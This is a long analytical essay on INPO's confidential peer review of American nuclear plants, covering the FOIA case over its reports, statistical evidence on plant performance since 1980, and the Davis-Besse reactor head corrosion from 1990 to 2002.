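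A utility's willingness to accept its ranking may matter even more. If ratings appeared in the press, a utility would have to consider state price commissions, lawsuits and local opposition, and would have good reason to fight every poor mark. Reviewers on loan from other utilities might hesitate to write anything a lawyer could later use against the plant or against their own. Ratings would probably drift upwards. In a closed meeting, INPO can tell a chief executive that his plant is among the worst in the country, and he can admit it without harming the company.

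Peach Bottom supports only part of this argument. INPO was blunt in private, but confidentiality did not stop Philadelphia Electric from becoming defensive. Its managers contested the findings line by line in a closed meeting. Change at the top came only after Pate shared the findings with the whole board, the co-owners and the regulator. The ability to threaten wider disclosure may be more useful than permanent secrecy or routine publication, though one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

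The strongest objection is that outsiders cannot check the reviewer. People living near Peach Bottom did not know in 1986 that the industry's own experts considered it one of the four worst plants they had recently evaluated. Outsiders also could not ask why INPO had raised the plant's rating that autumn, while operators were falling asleep. That mistake is known only because the file became public, and INPO may have made very few others like it, or many.

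Secrecy also creates a problem for the NRC, which cannot rely on INPO's findings without basing public decisions on evidence the public cannot examine. But ignoring the findings would waste the work of some of the best-informed inspectors in the country.

### Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC

A long court case decided how much of INPO's work the public could obtain from the government. INPO had voluntarily given the NRC a series of its reports on events at nuclear plants. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to see a federal agency's records unless an exemption applies. The NRC refused under Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

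The courts then defined "confidential" by a test from a 1974 case, *National Parks*. An agency could withhold commercial information if disclosure would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would cause substantial competitive harm to the company that supplied it. The second condition did not fit INPO well, because its members barely competed. The argument was therefore about whether disclosure would make it harder for the NRC to obtain information that it already had a general power to demand.

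The lower court sided with the NRC in 1986 and again in 1990. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit sent the case back in 1987 for evidence of how disclosure would damage the quality of the reports, and on the second appeal a panel wanted still more evidence. But two of the panel's three judges suggested that the full court should reconsider the test itself.

The full court did so in August 1992 and ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The Justice Department's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) sets out the reasoning. The government will get any information that the law requires a company to hand over, so it mainly needs that information to be reliable, but it also needs companies to keep volunteering other information. The court therefore kept the old test for compulsory submissions and adopted a simpler one for voluntary submissions, which lets an agency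 withhold commercial information that the supplier does not normally make public. The NRC no longer had to prove that publishing INPO's reports would do harm.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. The American Journalism Review's *Restrained Optimism Over Ruth Ginsburg* reports that she had also written the 1987 opinion and believed Congress had meant the act to favour disclosure. Awkwardly, the majority's rule lets an agency with the power to demand a document accept it as a voluntary submission instead. The public then loses the right to see it, mainly because the supplier customarily keeps such information secret.

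The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993 but replaced both tests in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a dispute about food-stamp sales. Under the new rule, commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* notes that the court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. INPO's reports would seem to qualify either way, since INPO keeps them private and the NRC has agreed to protect them.

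The case concerned INPO's reports on events, which the NRC held in its files. The plant evaluations are harder to obtain because NRC inspectors may not take copies, so the agency normally has no record for anyone to request.

### What the NRC did with INPO's work

In May 1990, two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, asked GAO whether the NRC was substituting INPO's work for its own. GAO interviewed both organisations, searched the NRC's files, and found no evidence that the NRC was doing this with INPO's plant evaluations. But the interviews relied on the organisations' own accounts, and the files would not show whether a resident inspector had looked less hard at something because INPO had praised it.

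GAO also examined licensing, where neither the NRC nor the panels of judges that heard disputes over new plants routinely used INPO's evaluations. A panel considered only the issues that the parties had raised. If an evaluation bore on one of those issues, the company seeking the licence was supposed to disclose it, but INPO had to do so only under subpoena. The NRC's resident inspectors could read the evaluations but might not know which issues were in dispute. Opponents of a plant had not seen its evaluations, so they would have had difficulty requesting the relevant parts.

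The clearest case of reliance on INPO was the NRC's habit of dropping a notice when INPO had already warned operators. An agreement between the two organisations, revised in October 1988, encouraged this by committing the NRC to make reasonable efforts to check INPO's reports before issuing a notice.

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, was much harsher in 1996. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a title quoting a 1987 remark by an NRC official, it accused the agency of letting the industry regulate itself. POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had not made, some of them for problems the NRC had declared resolved as early as 1978. The NRC had not yet verified another 389 that operators reported as complete. Of 62 high-priority issues affecting many plants, the agency had closed 33 without requiring any change.

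Part of the explanation is that the NRC considered an issue resolved once it had either set a requirement or documented a decision that none was needed. Some of those 33 decisions may have been right. The NRC also maintained that operators were responsible for safety and that its inspectors could only sample their work. Plants' failure to make the outstanding improvements, particularly the oldest, is harder to defend.

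POGO's complaint was mainly about the regulator, but it also suggests a limit to peer pressure. The group quotes Ivan Selin, a former NRC chairman, as saying that the industry's first response to the problem with motor-operated valves was "to deny its existence without investigation". A ranking puts pressure on the plants at the bottom, but if every plant has the same defect and would have to pay to fix it, none looks worse than the others, and the executives at the annual meeting have little reason to press one another about it.

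## Plant performance after 1980 and what peer review contributed

American reactors ran much more of the time in 2000 than in 1980 and broke down far less often. INPO's supporters usually cite this improvement as proof that peer review works. In August 2010, when a White House commission was considering whether the oil industry needed its own INPO after the Deepwater Horizon spill, Claims Journal reported that utility officials credited INPO's standards, plant audits and training accreditation with three decades of rising output. They may be right, but the NRC, the state price commissions and the plants' owners also changed a great deal over those decades, and economists have measured the effects of some of these changes better than INPO's.

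### The record from 1980 to 2019

The usual measure of output is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produced as a share of what it would have produced at full power all the time. Claims Journal put it at about 60 percent for American reactors in the year after Three Mile Island and above 90 percent for the three years to 2010. It reached a record 93.4 percent in 2018, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), which uses public INPO and NRC data collected by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

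INPO tracks a slightly different figure, the capability factor. As INPO and WANO now define it, this measures what a plant was able to produce and excludes losses its managers could not control, such as faults on the grid.

| Measure | Early figure | Later figures | Who compiled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability factor, industry median | 62.7% (1980) | 91.1% (2000), 93.4% (2018) | INPO |
| Unplanned automatic scrams a year, median | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) | INPO |
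| Unplanned scrams a year, all reactors | 285 (1988) | 80 (1998), 44 (2018) | Nuclear Energy Institute, from public data |

INPO gets its data from its own members, so outsiders have to take some of it on trust. Scrams are hard to hide, however, because operators must report them to the NRC.

Workers' radiation doses also fell. INPO reported that the collective dose in 2018 was about a seventh of its 1980s level. The Nuclear Energy Institute found that the average measurable dose per worker had dropped by a factor of eight over 40 years.

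The NRC tracked eight indicators of its own, including scrams, radiation exposure, forced outages and "significant events", a category for the more serious incidents. Its chairman, Shirley Jackson, said in 1997 that these indicators had kept improving over the previous 12 years. INPO reported no significant operational events in 2018.

The weaker plants improved along with the rest. INPO combines its indicators into an index, and by the end of the 2010s the lower quartile on that index was above the 2006 median. In 2000 the NRC introduced a new oversight system that sorts reactors into five columns by how much attention they need. About three quarters of the reactors were in the best column in the first year, and all of them were at the end of 2019.

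### Why the trend does not show that INPO caused it

The simplest comparison, between plants that INPO reviewed and plants it did not, is impossible because there were no unreviewed plants. The early monograph *INPO status and evaluation program* records that every utility with a nuclear plant in operation or under construction belonged to the institute, and that INPO completed an evaluation of 50 operating stations in December 1981. The first round of reviews was therefore too quick to allow much comparison between plants visited early and plants visited late.

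Comparing the United States with other countries doesn't show the effect of peer review much better. INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, told a Senate committee in 2019 that the American industry was the best-performing in the world by WANO's standards. But by then WANO was also reviewing the foreign plants, and those plants had different regulators, reactor designs and electricity markets.

The NRC was also pressing the same plants to improve during these years. After Three Mile Island it required better control rooms and more training, inspected more often, and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. In the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. The two organisations' work is hard to separate. In training, for example, INPO accredited the programmes while the NRC demanded improvements. American utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71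 in 1988, and their training staff increased eightfold in a decade in which the number of operating plants rose by 66 percent.

Financial incentives are another possible cause. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, describe how state commissions became more willing after the accident to stop utilities from passing operating costs on to customers. Some states also rewarded good performance directly. From 1988, for example, California paid the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed rate for every kilowatt-hour it generated, and the plant's capacity factor rose substantially. By the end of 1990, 60 reactors in 16 states were under some kind of incentive scheme, though studies at the time found mixed results.

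Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, considers INPO far more effective than the NRC, but even he attributes much of the 1980s rise in capacity factors to demand catching up with an oversupply of power stations. This explanation seems weaker than the others. Nuclear fuel is cheap, so a utility with too many plants will normally cut back coal and gas first. Low demand also should not reduce the capability factor, which rose by nearly 30 percentage points between 1980 and 2000.

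Closing the worst plants would also have raised the average. The Nuclear Energy Institute calculated the NRC's indicators for the years after 2000 with and without the plants that later shut down, and found little difference. For the earlier period, the best evidence is a study that followed the same plants from before the accident until 1991.

### Unplanned outages after Three Mile Island

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, studied the 47 American plants of more than 200 megawatts that were in commercial operation before 1976. They divided the plants' history from 1976 to 1991 into 5,349 operating spells, each lasting from a reactor's startup until it next went out of service. The average spell lasted 26 days from 1976 to 1979 and 53 days from 1986 to 1991.

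Longer spells could have reflected changes in when plants refuelled or how long they had been down for repairs. A reactor is more likely to break down just after a long outage, for instance. David and colleagues therefore estimated the hazard of an unplanned outage, meaning the risk that a reactor still running on a given day will break down at that point. Their model has the form

h(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(α + βx)

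where t is the time since startup and λ₀(t) is a pattern of risk common to all plants. The term α is different for each plant in each of three periods (1976–1979, 1980–1985 and 1986–1991). The variables in x adjust for the time since refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was in its first year. Changes in α therefore show how a plant's risk changed under otherwise comparable conditions.

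The average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–1985 than before the accident, and 49 percent lower in 1986–1991 (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 54 percent). Risk fell at all but three plants, and the drop was statistically significant at 27. Closures can't explain the decline, because the model compares each plant with its own earlier record.

David and colleagues could not say definitively how much of the improvement came from the reforms after Three Mile Island, but they gave two reasons for thinking the reforms played a major role. Plants usually improve fastest when they are new, but these plants improved faster after 1985, when they were entering or already well into their second decade. The timing also fits reforms that took years to carry out.

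The plants that had been breaking down most often also improved the most. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. INPO and the NRC had both made fewer scrams an explicit goal and had reason to concentrate on the worst plants. But neither always succeeded. Peach Bottom's two reactors, whose owner received warnings from INPO for years, were among the 19 that showed no significant change.

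The pattern could partly be regression to the mean, because a plant with an unusually bad few years tends to do better afterwards without any help. David and colleagues rejected this explanation because the plants with unusually low risk had not got worse. Their answer is only partly convincing, since the average risk had halved in the meantime. Oyster Creek in New Jersey and Nine Mile Point 1 in New York had been well below the old average risk, and both ended up above the new one. Some of the catching up may therefore have been chance, but regression to the mean would not make the average fall by half.

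The study also supports one of INPO's basic assumptions, that management matters a great deal. Brunswick 2 in North Carolina and Cooper in Nebraska were General Electric reactors of similar size that started up within about a year of each other. Before the accident, Brunswick 2 was about four times as likely as Cooper to have an unplanned outage. By contrast, at ten of the 11 sites where one utility ran two or three of the reactors in the sample, the reactors' records did not differ significantly. Those reactors usually shared a design as well as a management, so this evidence is only suggestive.

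The data cannot show what INPO or the NRC would have achieved alone, because both were active at every plant throughout the later periods. David and colleagues refer to "NRC-led efforts" to improve safety in their abstract, but describe the work of both organisations in the article itself.

### What happened when utilities sold their reactors

The restructuring of the electricity markets was easier for economists to study, because it affected only some of the plants. At the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every American reactor. They sold 36 between 1999 and 2002 and another 12 between 2004 and 2007 to independent companies that sold power in competitive wholesale markets, and they kept the other 55.

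Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, used this split to estimate the effect of the change in ownership. With 40 years of monthly data on every American reactor, they compared the change in performance at the reactors that were sold with the change at those the utilities kept. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. They found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. The gain was largest in spring and autumn, when most refuelling takes place. They valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year.

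Consolidation explained very little of the increase, even though the three largest companies came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity. This is slightly surprising, since a company with many reactors can spread good practice among them. One possible reason is that INPO was already spreading it among all the companies, but Davis and Wolfram did not test this.

Utilities did not choose at random which reactors to sell. If they had mostly sold plants that were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high. Davis and Wolfram ran further regressions to address this. A later article, *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019), replicated the increase in output.

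INPO reviewed the reactors in both groups, so it cannot have caused the 10 percent gain unless it treated the groups differently. But restructuring cannot account for most of the improvement since 1980. A gain of 10 percent at 48 of 103 reactors raises the whole industry's capacity factor by four or five percentage points, and the total rise was about 30. Most of that rise also came too early to be a result of the sales. Unplanned scrams had already fallen from 285 to 80 by 1998, before the first sale, and the median capability factor passed 91 percent in 2000, when the sales were just beginning. Some utilities may have started to improve in the 1990s because they saw competition coming, which would make the full effect of restructuring larger than the estimate, but the progress of the 1980s would still be hard to attribute to restructuring.

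Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with the same kind of comparison and several measures of safety, and found that safety improved after the sales. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, a summary for general readers, claims only that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Hausman attributes the improvement to competitive markets, which give managers a financial interest in avoiding incidents. But the NRC and INPO were watching the new owners as well as the old ones, so the result does not show whether the profit motive would have been enough on its own.

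### INPO's ratings and the evidence from inside the industry

INPO's ratings could provide a more direct test. If reviewers can recognise a plant in decline, plants rated 4 or 5 should later have more trouble than plants rated 1. Nobody appears to have published such a test. INPO has the ratings and later plant records needed for one, but outside researchers do not have the ratings.

To show that sending a team was worthwhile, INPO would also have to demonstrate that its ratings predicted trouble better than data anyone could already see. A statistical study in the NRC's files found that, on most indicators, a plant's past performance was the most consistent predictor of its future performance. A rating that merely summarised last year's scrams would therefore predict next year's fairly well. Low ratings complicate the test because they bring extra help and attention, so a plant that responds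 well will make the reviewers look too pessimistic.

Others have found this kind of research difficult even with a plant's cooperation. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, tried to find out whether early signs of organisational trouble predicted later results at nuclear plants. Because of problems with the data, it could do the statistical analysis at only one plant, and for only a few indicators.

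Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* explains how INPO could change a utility's behaviour, but does not estimate how many scrams this prevented. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Rees groups most of the Kemeny Commission's recommendations under four headings: management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience, and professionalism. INPO's programmes match these closely, so INPO was working on the weaknesses that investigators had identified. This makes it more plausible that INPO contributed to the improvement.

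There are signs that INPO got top managers involved. In 2010 Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he was "always clear about what is going on at Cook 1 and 2", his company's reactors in Michigan, but less clear about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. He called chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success. Morris was praising INPO, but he was also describing his own habits, which he was in a good position to know.

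Accounts of individual plants often conflict about who deserves the credit. All three reactors at Palo Verde in Arizona spent more than four years of the 2000s outside the NRC's best column. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), which often criticises the NRC, called the plant a success for the agency's new oversight system. It said the owner at first blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies for the decline that the NRC's indicators and inspectors had detected. But a commenter on Devanney's article said INPO helped turn Palo Verde around. The article also carries a remark, apparently from someone who had worked at a plant, that staff would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but fight the NRC when they thought it justified. These comments are weak evidence, but they fit Rees's view that operators accepted INPO's judgement more readily than the regulator's. Both organisations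 may have been necessary at Palo Verde.

The overall evidence makes it likely that INPO contributed to the improvement, particularly in the 1980s and early 1990s, but nobody has a sound estimate of how much.

### Reliability and safety

Most of these figures measure how reliably plants ran, which matters a great deal to the owner. A plant of 894 megawatts, about the size of Davis-Besse, would produce 7.83 million megawatt-hours a year if it ran at full power for all 8,760 hours. At a capacity factor of 60 percent it would produce 4.70 million, and at 90 percent 7.05 million, a difference of about 2.35 million. At the wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour that Davis and Wolfram treat as typical, the extra electricity is worth $141 million. The extra fuel, at $7 per megawatt-hour, costs about $16 million, and most other costs stay the same because the staff are on site whether or not the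 reactor is running.

Who keeps the remaining $125 million depends on the market. Under traditional price regulation, a utility whose reactor broke down ran its more expensive plants instead, and the state commission usually adjusted customers' bills to cover the cost. Davis and Wolfram say that commissions could refuse but rarely did, partly because it was hard to tell bad management from bad luck. Rust and Rothwell give more weight to the refusals. Either way, an independent company selling at market prices has a much stronger reason to keep its reactor running.

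Much of what such a company does to earn the money also makes the plant safer. It maintains pumps before they fail, trains its crews to avoid mistakes and learns from breakdowns elsewhere. Reducing scrams itself improves safety, because a scram from high power puts heavy mechanical and thermal loads on the equipment, and something else may fail while the crew is dealing with the original fault. Each scram also relies on safety systems that may fail.

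But the same financial incentive can work against safety. One day's output from the 894-megawatt plant is worth nearly $1.3 million and takes about $150,000 of fuel to produce. A manager who isn't sure whether a fault is serious can therefore earn the company more than $1.1 million for every day he delays shutting down to inspect it. If the fault proves harmless, the plant's performance figures will be better than those of a similar plant that shut down to check.

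Refuelling outages are similarly hard to interpret. Their average length has fallen to about a third of what it was in the 1990s, which was one of the main reasons for the high capacity factors. A shorter outage raises the capacity factor whether it results from good planning or from less time spent examining parts that people can reach only when the reactor is shut down.

David and colleagues considered whether operators might have reduced unplanned outages by tolerating more abnormal events. They thought this unlikely in the United States, because reactors scram automatically when certain measurements go outside set limits, and the NRC would have noticed if utilities had loosened those limits. This is a good answer for sudden faults that trigger an automatic shutdown, but it does not cover slow damage, such as corrosion, that may trigger nothing for years.

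Three Mile Island is the clearest example of a plant with few unplanned outages and a dangerous flaw. Of the 47 plants that David and colleagues studied, Three Mile Island 1, the sister of the reactor that melted, had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage before the accident, at a quarter of the average. Its cooling system valve had the same flaw that played a major part in the accident next door.

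The Nuclear Energy Institute made the strongest attempt to directly connect reliability with safety. It used the NRC's computer models of six common types of plant to estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core. It ran each model twice, once with data on equipment failures and other initial faults from before the reforms of the 1990s, and once with recent data. The estimated frequency of core damage fell by a factor of 4.3 on average. For one common Westinghouse design, it fell from about once in 10,000 years of operation to once in 69,000.

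That is substantial evidence that more reliable plants are safer in important respects. The Nuclear Energy Institute attributes the improvement to the NRC's decision to concentrate on the most significant risks, but the calculation shows only that faults became less frequent, not why. The models also assume that a plant complies fully with the regulations and the terms of its licence. They therefore leave out undiscovered damage, such as the corrosion of the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse, which continued while the plant's performance indicators looked good.

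## The corrosion at Davis-Besse, 1990 to 2002

Davis-Besse, near Oak Harbor in Ohio, has a pressurised water reactor from the same designer as the reactor that melted at Three Mile Island. During the 1990s, cracks opened in several of its nozzles, the metal tubes that carry the control rod drives through the reactor vessel head. Cooling water seeped out, and the acid in it slowly dissolved the steel around the nozzles. The leak was too small to force a shutdown or reduce the plant's output. Staff saw its effects for years and kept cleaning them up without finding the cause. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, finished in September 2002, reconstructs this history.

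### How a small leak dissolves thick steel

The reactor's cooling water is kept at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. It contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The acid is dilute, at most about 2,000 parts per million, and at that strength it generally does not corrode the plant's materials. The reactor vessel head is 6.63 inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining, or cladding, on the inside. The designers relied on the carbon steel to hold the pressure and on the cladding only to resist corrosion.

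Sixty-nine nozzles, each about four inches across, pass through the head. They are made of Alloy 600, which is mainly nickel, chromium and iron. The alloy resists ordinary corrosion well, but it can crack after years under tension in hot water, a process called stress corrosion cracking. Much of the tension dates from installation, when welders joined each nozzle to the inside of the head and the weld pulled on the surrounding metal as it cooled and shrank.

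Davis-Besse's nozzles were especially vulnerable, according to the inspection team that the NRC (2002) sent to the plant. The head ran at 605°F, slightly hotter than at similar plants, and heat speeds up cracking. Four of the five nozzles that cracked also came from a single batch of metal, and other nozzles made from that batch had already cracked at the Oconee plant in South Carolina.

Once a crack goes through a nozzle, water enters the narrow gap between the nozzle and the head. The inspection team calculated that a leak of a thousandth of a gallon a minute would deposit about 15 pounds of acid in a year. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the nozzles, but it allowed up to one gallon a minute from sources the operator had not identified. A cracked nozzle could therefore leak for years without bringing the total near the one-gallon limit.

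When the water escapes, it flashes to steam and leaves white boric acid crystals that look like popcorn. Dry crystals do little harm to a hot reactor vessel head, but if more water keeps arriving, the acid can form a concentrated solution that attacks carbon steel very quickly. Heat does not always keep the acid dry, because above about 365°F it can turn into a thick fluid, and molten acid can still contain 8 to 14 percent water.

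The NRC had published boric acid corrosion rates of up to 0.019 inches a year at 500°F but as much as 4.8 inches a year at lower temperatures. Those experiments did not reproduce the gap around a nozzle. A later test that resembled the gap more closely produced rates of up to 2.37 inches a year, and the task force cited nozzle-leak tests with rates of around 4 inches a year. At 4 inches a year, the acid would corrode through the reactor head in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuelling outages.

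The owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors had been far more optimistic. In 1993 they estimated that a leaking nozzle would remove 1.07 cubic inches of steel from the head each year, and that the head would still meet the engineering code for at least six years. The test results behind this figure included a warning that the loss would probably speed up as the hole grew. A straight-sided hole with an area of 20 square inches, the low end of the estimates for Davis-Besse, would mean the loss of about 130 cubic inches of steel, which would have taken more than 120 years at the owners' rate.

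Boric acid deposits may darken a little with age, but a red or rust-brown colour strongly suggests that they contain corroded steel. Davis-Besse's own corrosion procedure included this warning.

### Access openings and old deposits

A steel structure about 18 feet high surrounds the control rod drives on top of the head. Inside it, a layer of insulation sits only two inches above the head's highest point. Staff inspected the head by pushing a small camera on a pole through the "weep holes", 18 openings at the base of the structure, each five inches by seven. They could see the edge of the head well but very little of the centre. They had to clean the head through the same holes, with scrapers, brushes and a vacuum cleaner.

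In March 1990, staff proposed cutting several large access openings in the structure. The operator cancelled the project in September 1992, saying that better cameras had made the openings unnecessary and that recent cleaning had gone well. An engineer requested the openings again in May 1994, noting that staff could not inspect or clean the whole head and that the industry was worried about cracked nozzles. Only one other plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor still lacked such openings.

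The plant approved the request that July, but its planning committees postponed the work at least 11 times. In 1998 they scheduled it for the 2002 outage, then moved it to the next outage to meet spending targets. They also argued that safety did not require the openings, but this was hard to judge without a proper view of the head.

Leaking gaskets gave staff a familiar explanation for any acid they saw on the head. The drives are bolted to the nozzles at flanges above the insulation, and the gaskets there had often leaked. The water ran down through gaps in the insulation and left acid behind. Between 1990 and 1996 the operator fitted better gaskets to all the flanges, a few at each outage. The inspection team's account of what staff found, with some details from the task force, shows why leaking gaskets became a less convincing explanation.

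| Refuelling outage | Leaking flanges | Acid on the head |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 21 | Had run down the head as far as its bolts |
| 1993 | 14 | Separate brown and white patches, mostly near the centre |
| 1994 | 8 | No record of an inspection |
| 1996 | 0 | Powder and lumps, with rust-coloured deposits at one nozzle |
| 1998 | 1 | Uneven, rust-brown layer near the centre |
| 2000 | 5, one of them doubtful | Hard red-brown layer, over an inch thick, on much of the head |
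| 2002 | 0 | Layer several inches thick around 12 central nozzles |

Between the outages of 1994 and 1998 the flanges hardly leaked, yet acid kept building up on the reactor head. It had to be coming from somewhere else, most obviously a cracked nozzle. Staff could still attribute the deposits to old leaks because they had never cleaned the head completely, and they took the deposits' brown colour as a sign of age.

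In 1996 an engineer reported that limited access had prevented staff from following the corrosion procedure in full. They could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the head, and they could not tell whether the acid came from a flange or a nozzle. Managers replied that nozzle cracking was "of course a significant issue" but relatively unlikely. They left the report open for nearly three years, then closed it partly on the assumption that dry acid would not damage the head. The company's investigators later estimated that the crack in nozzle 3, near the centre of the head, had gone through the nozzle wall between 1994 and 1996, so the nozzle may already have been leaking.

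The 1998 videotape shows even less of the head. The camera seems to point up at the insulation rather than down at the steel, and it never shows the centre. On the tape, the inspectors declare the inspection complete without mentioning the acid visible in the picture. A second tape, of the cleaning, shows more of the centre and the acid that the vacuum cleaner could not remove.

A clean head is much easier to inspect, as Oconee shows. Its operator, Duke Energy, had removed all the old acid from Unit 3 during the previous outage, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In February 2001 its inspectors noticed fresh deposits at nine of the 69 nozzles, although the amounts were less than a cubic inch.

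### The spray valve, the air coolers and the filters

During the 1998 outage, Davis-Besse's staff saw how damaging boric acid could be when they found that a leak had badly corroded parts of a spray valve on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The leak resumed when the plant restarted, and they judged it acceptable. The reactor shut down three more times that summer, once because of a tornado, but they injected a sealant instead of repairing the valve.

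Then they noticed that some of the valve's nuts were missing. In October they shut the reactor down and discovered that some nuts were made of the wrong metal. The acid had dissolved 30 percent of one nut, 93 percent of another and all of a third. One engineer described a "sand dune" of acid against the wall of the containment, the building around the reactor.

The operator responded by changing its procedures and holding an hour of training, which some of the people who inspected the head in 2000 attended. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop. One lesson was that staff had not recognised red-brown acid as a sign of major damage. The last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" At the time, a thick layer of red-brown acid covered the centre of Davis-Besse's own reactor vessel head.

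Acid was also spreading through the containment as fine dust and clogging the coils of the air coolers. Staff cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. At first they could reasonably blame a temporary change to some pipes, which had let leakage from the pressuriser's relief valves escape into the building. The operator reversed the change in May 1999, and unidentified leakage fell from as much as 0.8 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. But it had normally been below 0.1 before the change, so some leakage was still unexplained.

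That summer the acid on the coolers turned rust-coloured. Staff cleaned the coolers another ten times by May 2001. The engineer in charge told the task force that he started the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as one was over.

The filters on the containment's radiation monitors were an even better clue. These monitors sampled the air partly to detect leaks, and staff normally changed their filters once a month. In May 1999 the filters began to collect a yellowish-brown material, and by November staff sometimes had to change them every day or two. The company sent some filters to an outside laboratory, and the results arrived in November. The material contained iron oxide that "probably was formed from a very small steam leak", and the laboratory did not think it came from general corrosion of bare metal in the building.

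This was close to the right diagnosis, more than two years before anyone saw the cavity. But the company concentrated on keeping the monitors running. It had already put large air filters in the containment, and it later moved the monitors' sampling points to places where they clogged less often. The task force thought the move had probably made the monitors worse at detecting leaks. The monitors still went out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002.

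None of these symptoms proved that a nozzle was leaking. The inspection team accepted that the leak rate varied too much to reveal a cracked nozzle on its own. But the leak rate, the iron oxide in the air and the rust-coloured acid on the head should together have led to a thorough search.

### The outage of April 2000

When the plant shut down for refuelling in April 2000, staff found red-brown boric acid that had flowed like lava out of the weep holes. On the videotape, the astonished inspectors describe "mountains" and "piles" of it. The camera got stuck, and in places the acid filled the gap between the head and the insulation. Staff broke some of it off with crowbars, then cleaned with heated, pressurised water.

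After the first day, someone removed the washing equipment without consulting the engineer in charge of the cleaning. That same day, crews moved the head back to the reactor, as the schedule required. A thick layer of acid remained around the central nozzles. The task force found no evidence that anyone had examined the steel underneath, yet according to the work record, the job had gone ahead "without deviations".

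The inspectors had also recorded five flanges as leaking, and four showed clear signs of it. At the fifth, directly above nozzle 3, acid had collected underneath the flange but not on its sides. The inspectors decided that this flange was probably leaking too, and apparently did not consider that the acid might have come up from the nozzle below.

The engineers left acid on the head because they thought that the head's heat would keep the acid dry, that nozzles near the edge were more likely to crack than those in the centre, and that cracks would appear first at Oconee, which was several years older. The reactor owners' analyses supported some of this. But leaking acid had corroded the heads of two other American reactors, Turkey Point 4 and Salem 2, in 1987. Most of the Davis-Besse staff the task force interviewed did not know about those cases.

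### Schedules, staffing and money

A manager who helped plan the April 2000 outage told the task force that the schedule had contributed to the decision not to clean the head completely. For years, outages had also left time to replace only some of the flange gaskets. The plant had repeatedly restarted with flanges and valves that staff knew were leaking.

The number of engineers also fell, from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and spending on engineering fell by almost 60 percent after adjusting for inflation. Some engineers did not report every problem they noticed, because management often made whoever reported a problem responsible for solving it. The task force did not study the effects of the cuts in detail, so its findings do not show that a larger staff would have found the leak.

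Turnover made it harder to notice gradual changes. Eleven of the 21 system engineers, each responsible for parts of the plant, had less than three years' experience in the job. Three people had been in charge of the reactor coolant system since 1995. The engineer who coordinated the boric acid programme also looked after several other systems, including emergency cooling pumps. Someone who had inspected the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000 would have had a much better chance of noticing how quickly the acid was accumulating.

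*Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), an internal report by the operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), concluded that managers had focused on production since the mid-1990s and treated minimum compliance with the regulations as enough for safety. Staff assumed a problem was not serious until someone proved it was. Managers rarely entered the containment, and the bonus scheme for senior staff rewarded production more than safety. The company had just brought in new senior managers, who had an interest in blaming the old ones, but the task force's evidence also supports the report's conclusion.

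The two investigations disagreed about whether the corrosion programme was adequate. FENOC's investigators thought it would have prevented serious damage if staff had followed it. The task force thought the written procedure lacked adequate guidance. It also warned that, at the corrosion rates in the tests, even a plant that ran such a programme properly might not find a leaking nozzle before the head was badly damaged. On that view, following the programme more carefully would have caught the leak at Davis-Besse, where the signs lasted for years, but might not catch a faster one elsewhere.

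### The discovery of March 2002

The company finally found the corrosion while checking nozzles for cracks. Inspectors at Oconee had discovered cracks running around nozzles rather than along them. These are more dangerous because a nozzle could break off completely, so the NRC asked similar plants to check for them. Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002 and tested all 69 nozzles with ultrasound. Five had cracks, and in nozzles 1, 2 and 3 the cracks went through the wall.

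On 5 March a machine was cutting away the damaged part of nozzle 3 when the machine unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. Workers stopped it and found that the nozzle had tipped against its neighbour, although more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Staff then washed the acid off the head and, by 7 March, could see a large cavity beside the nozzle.

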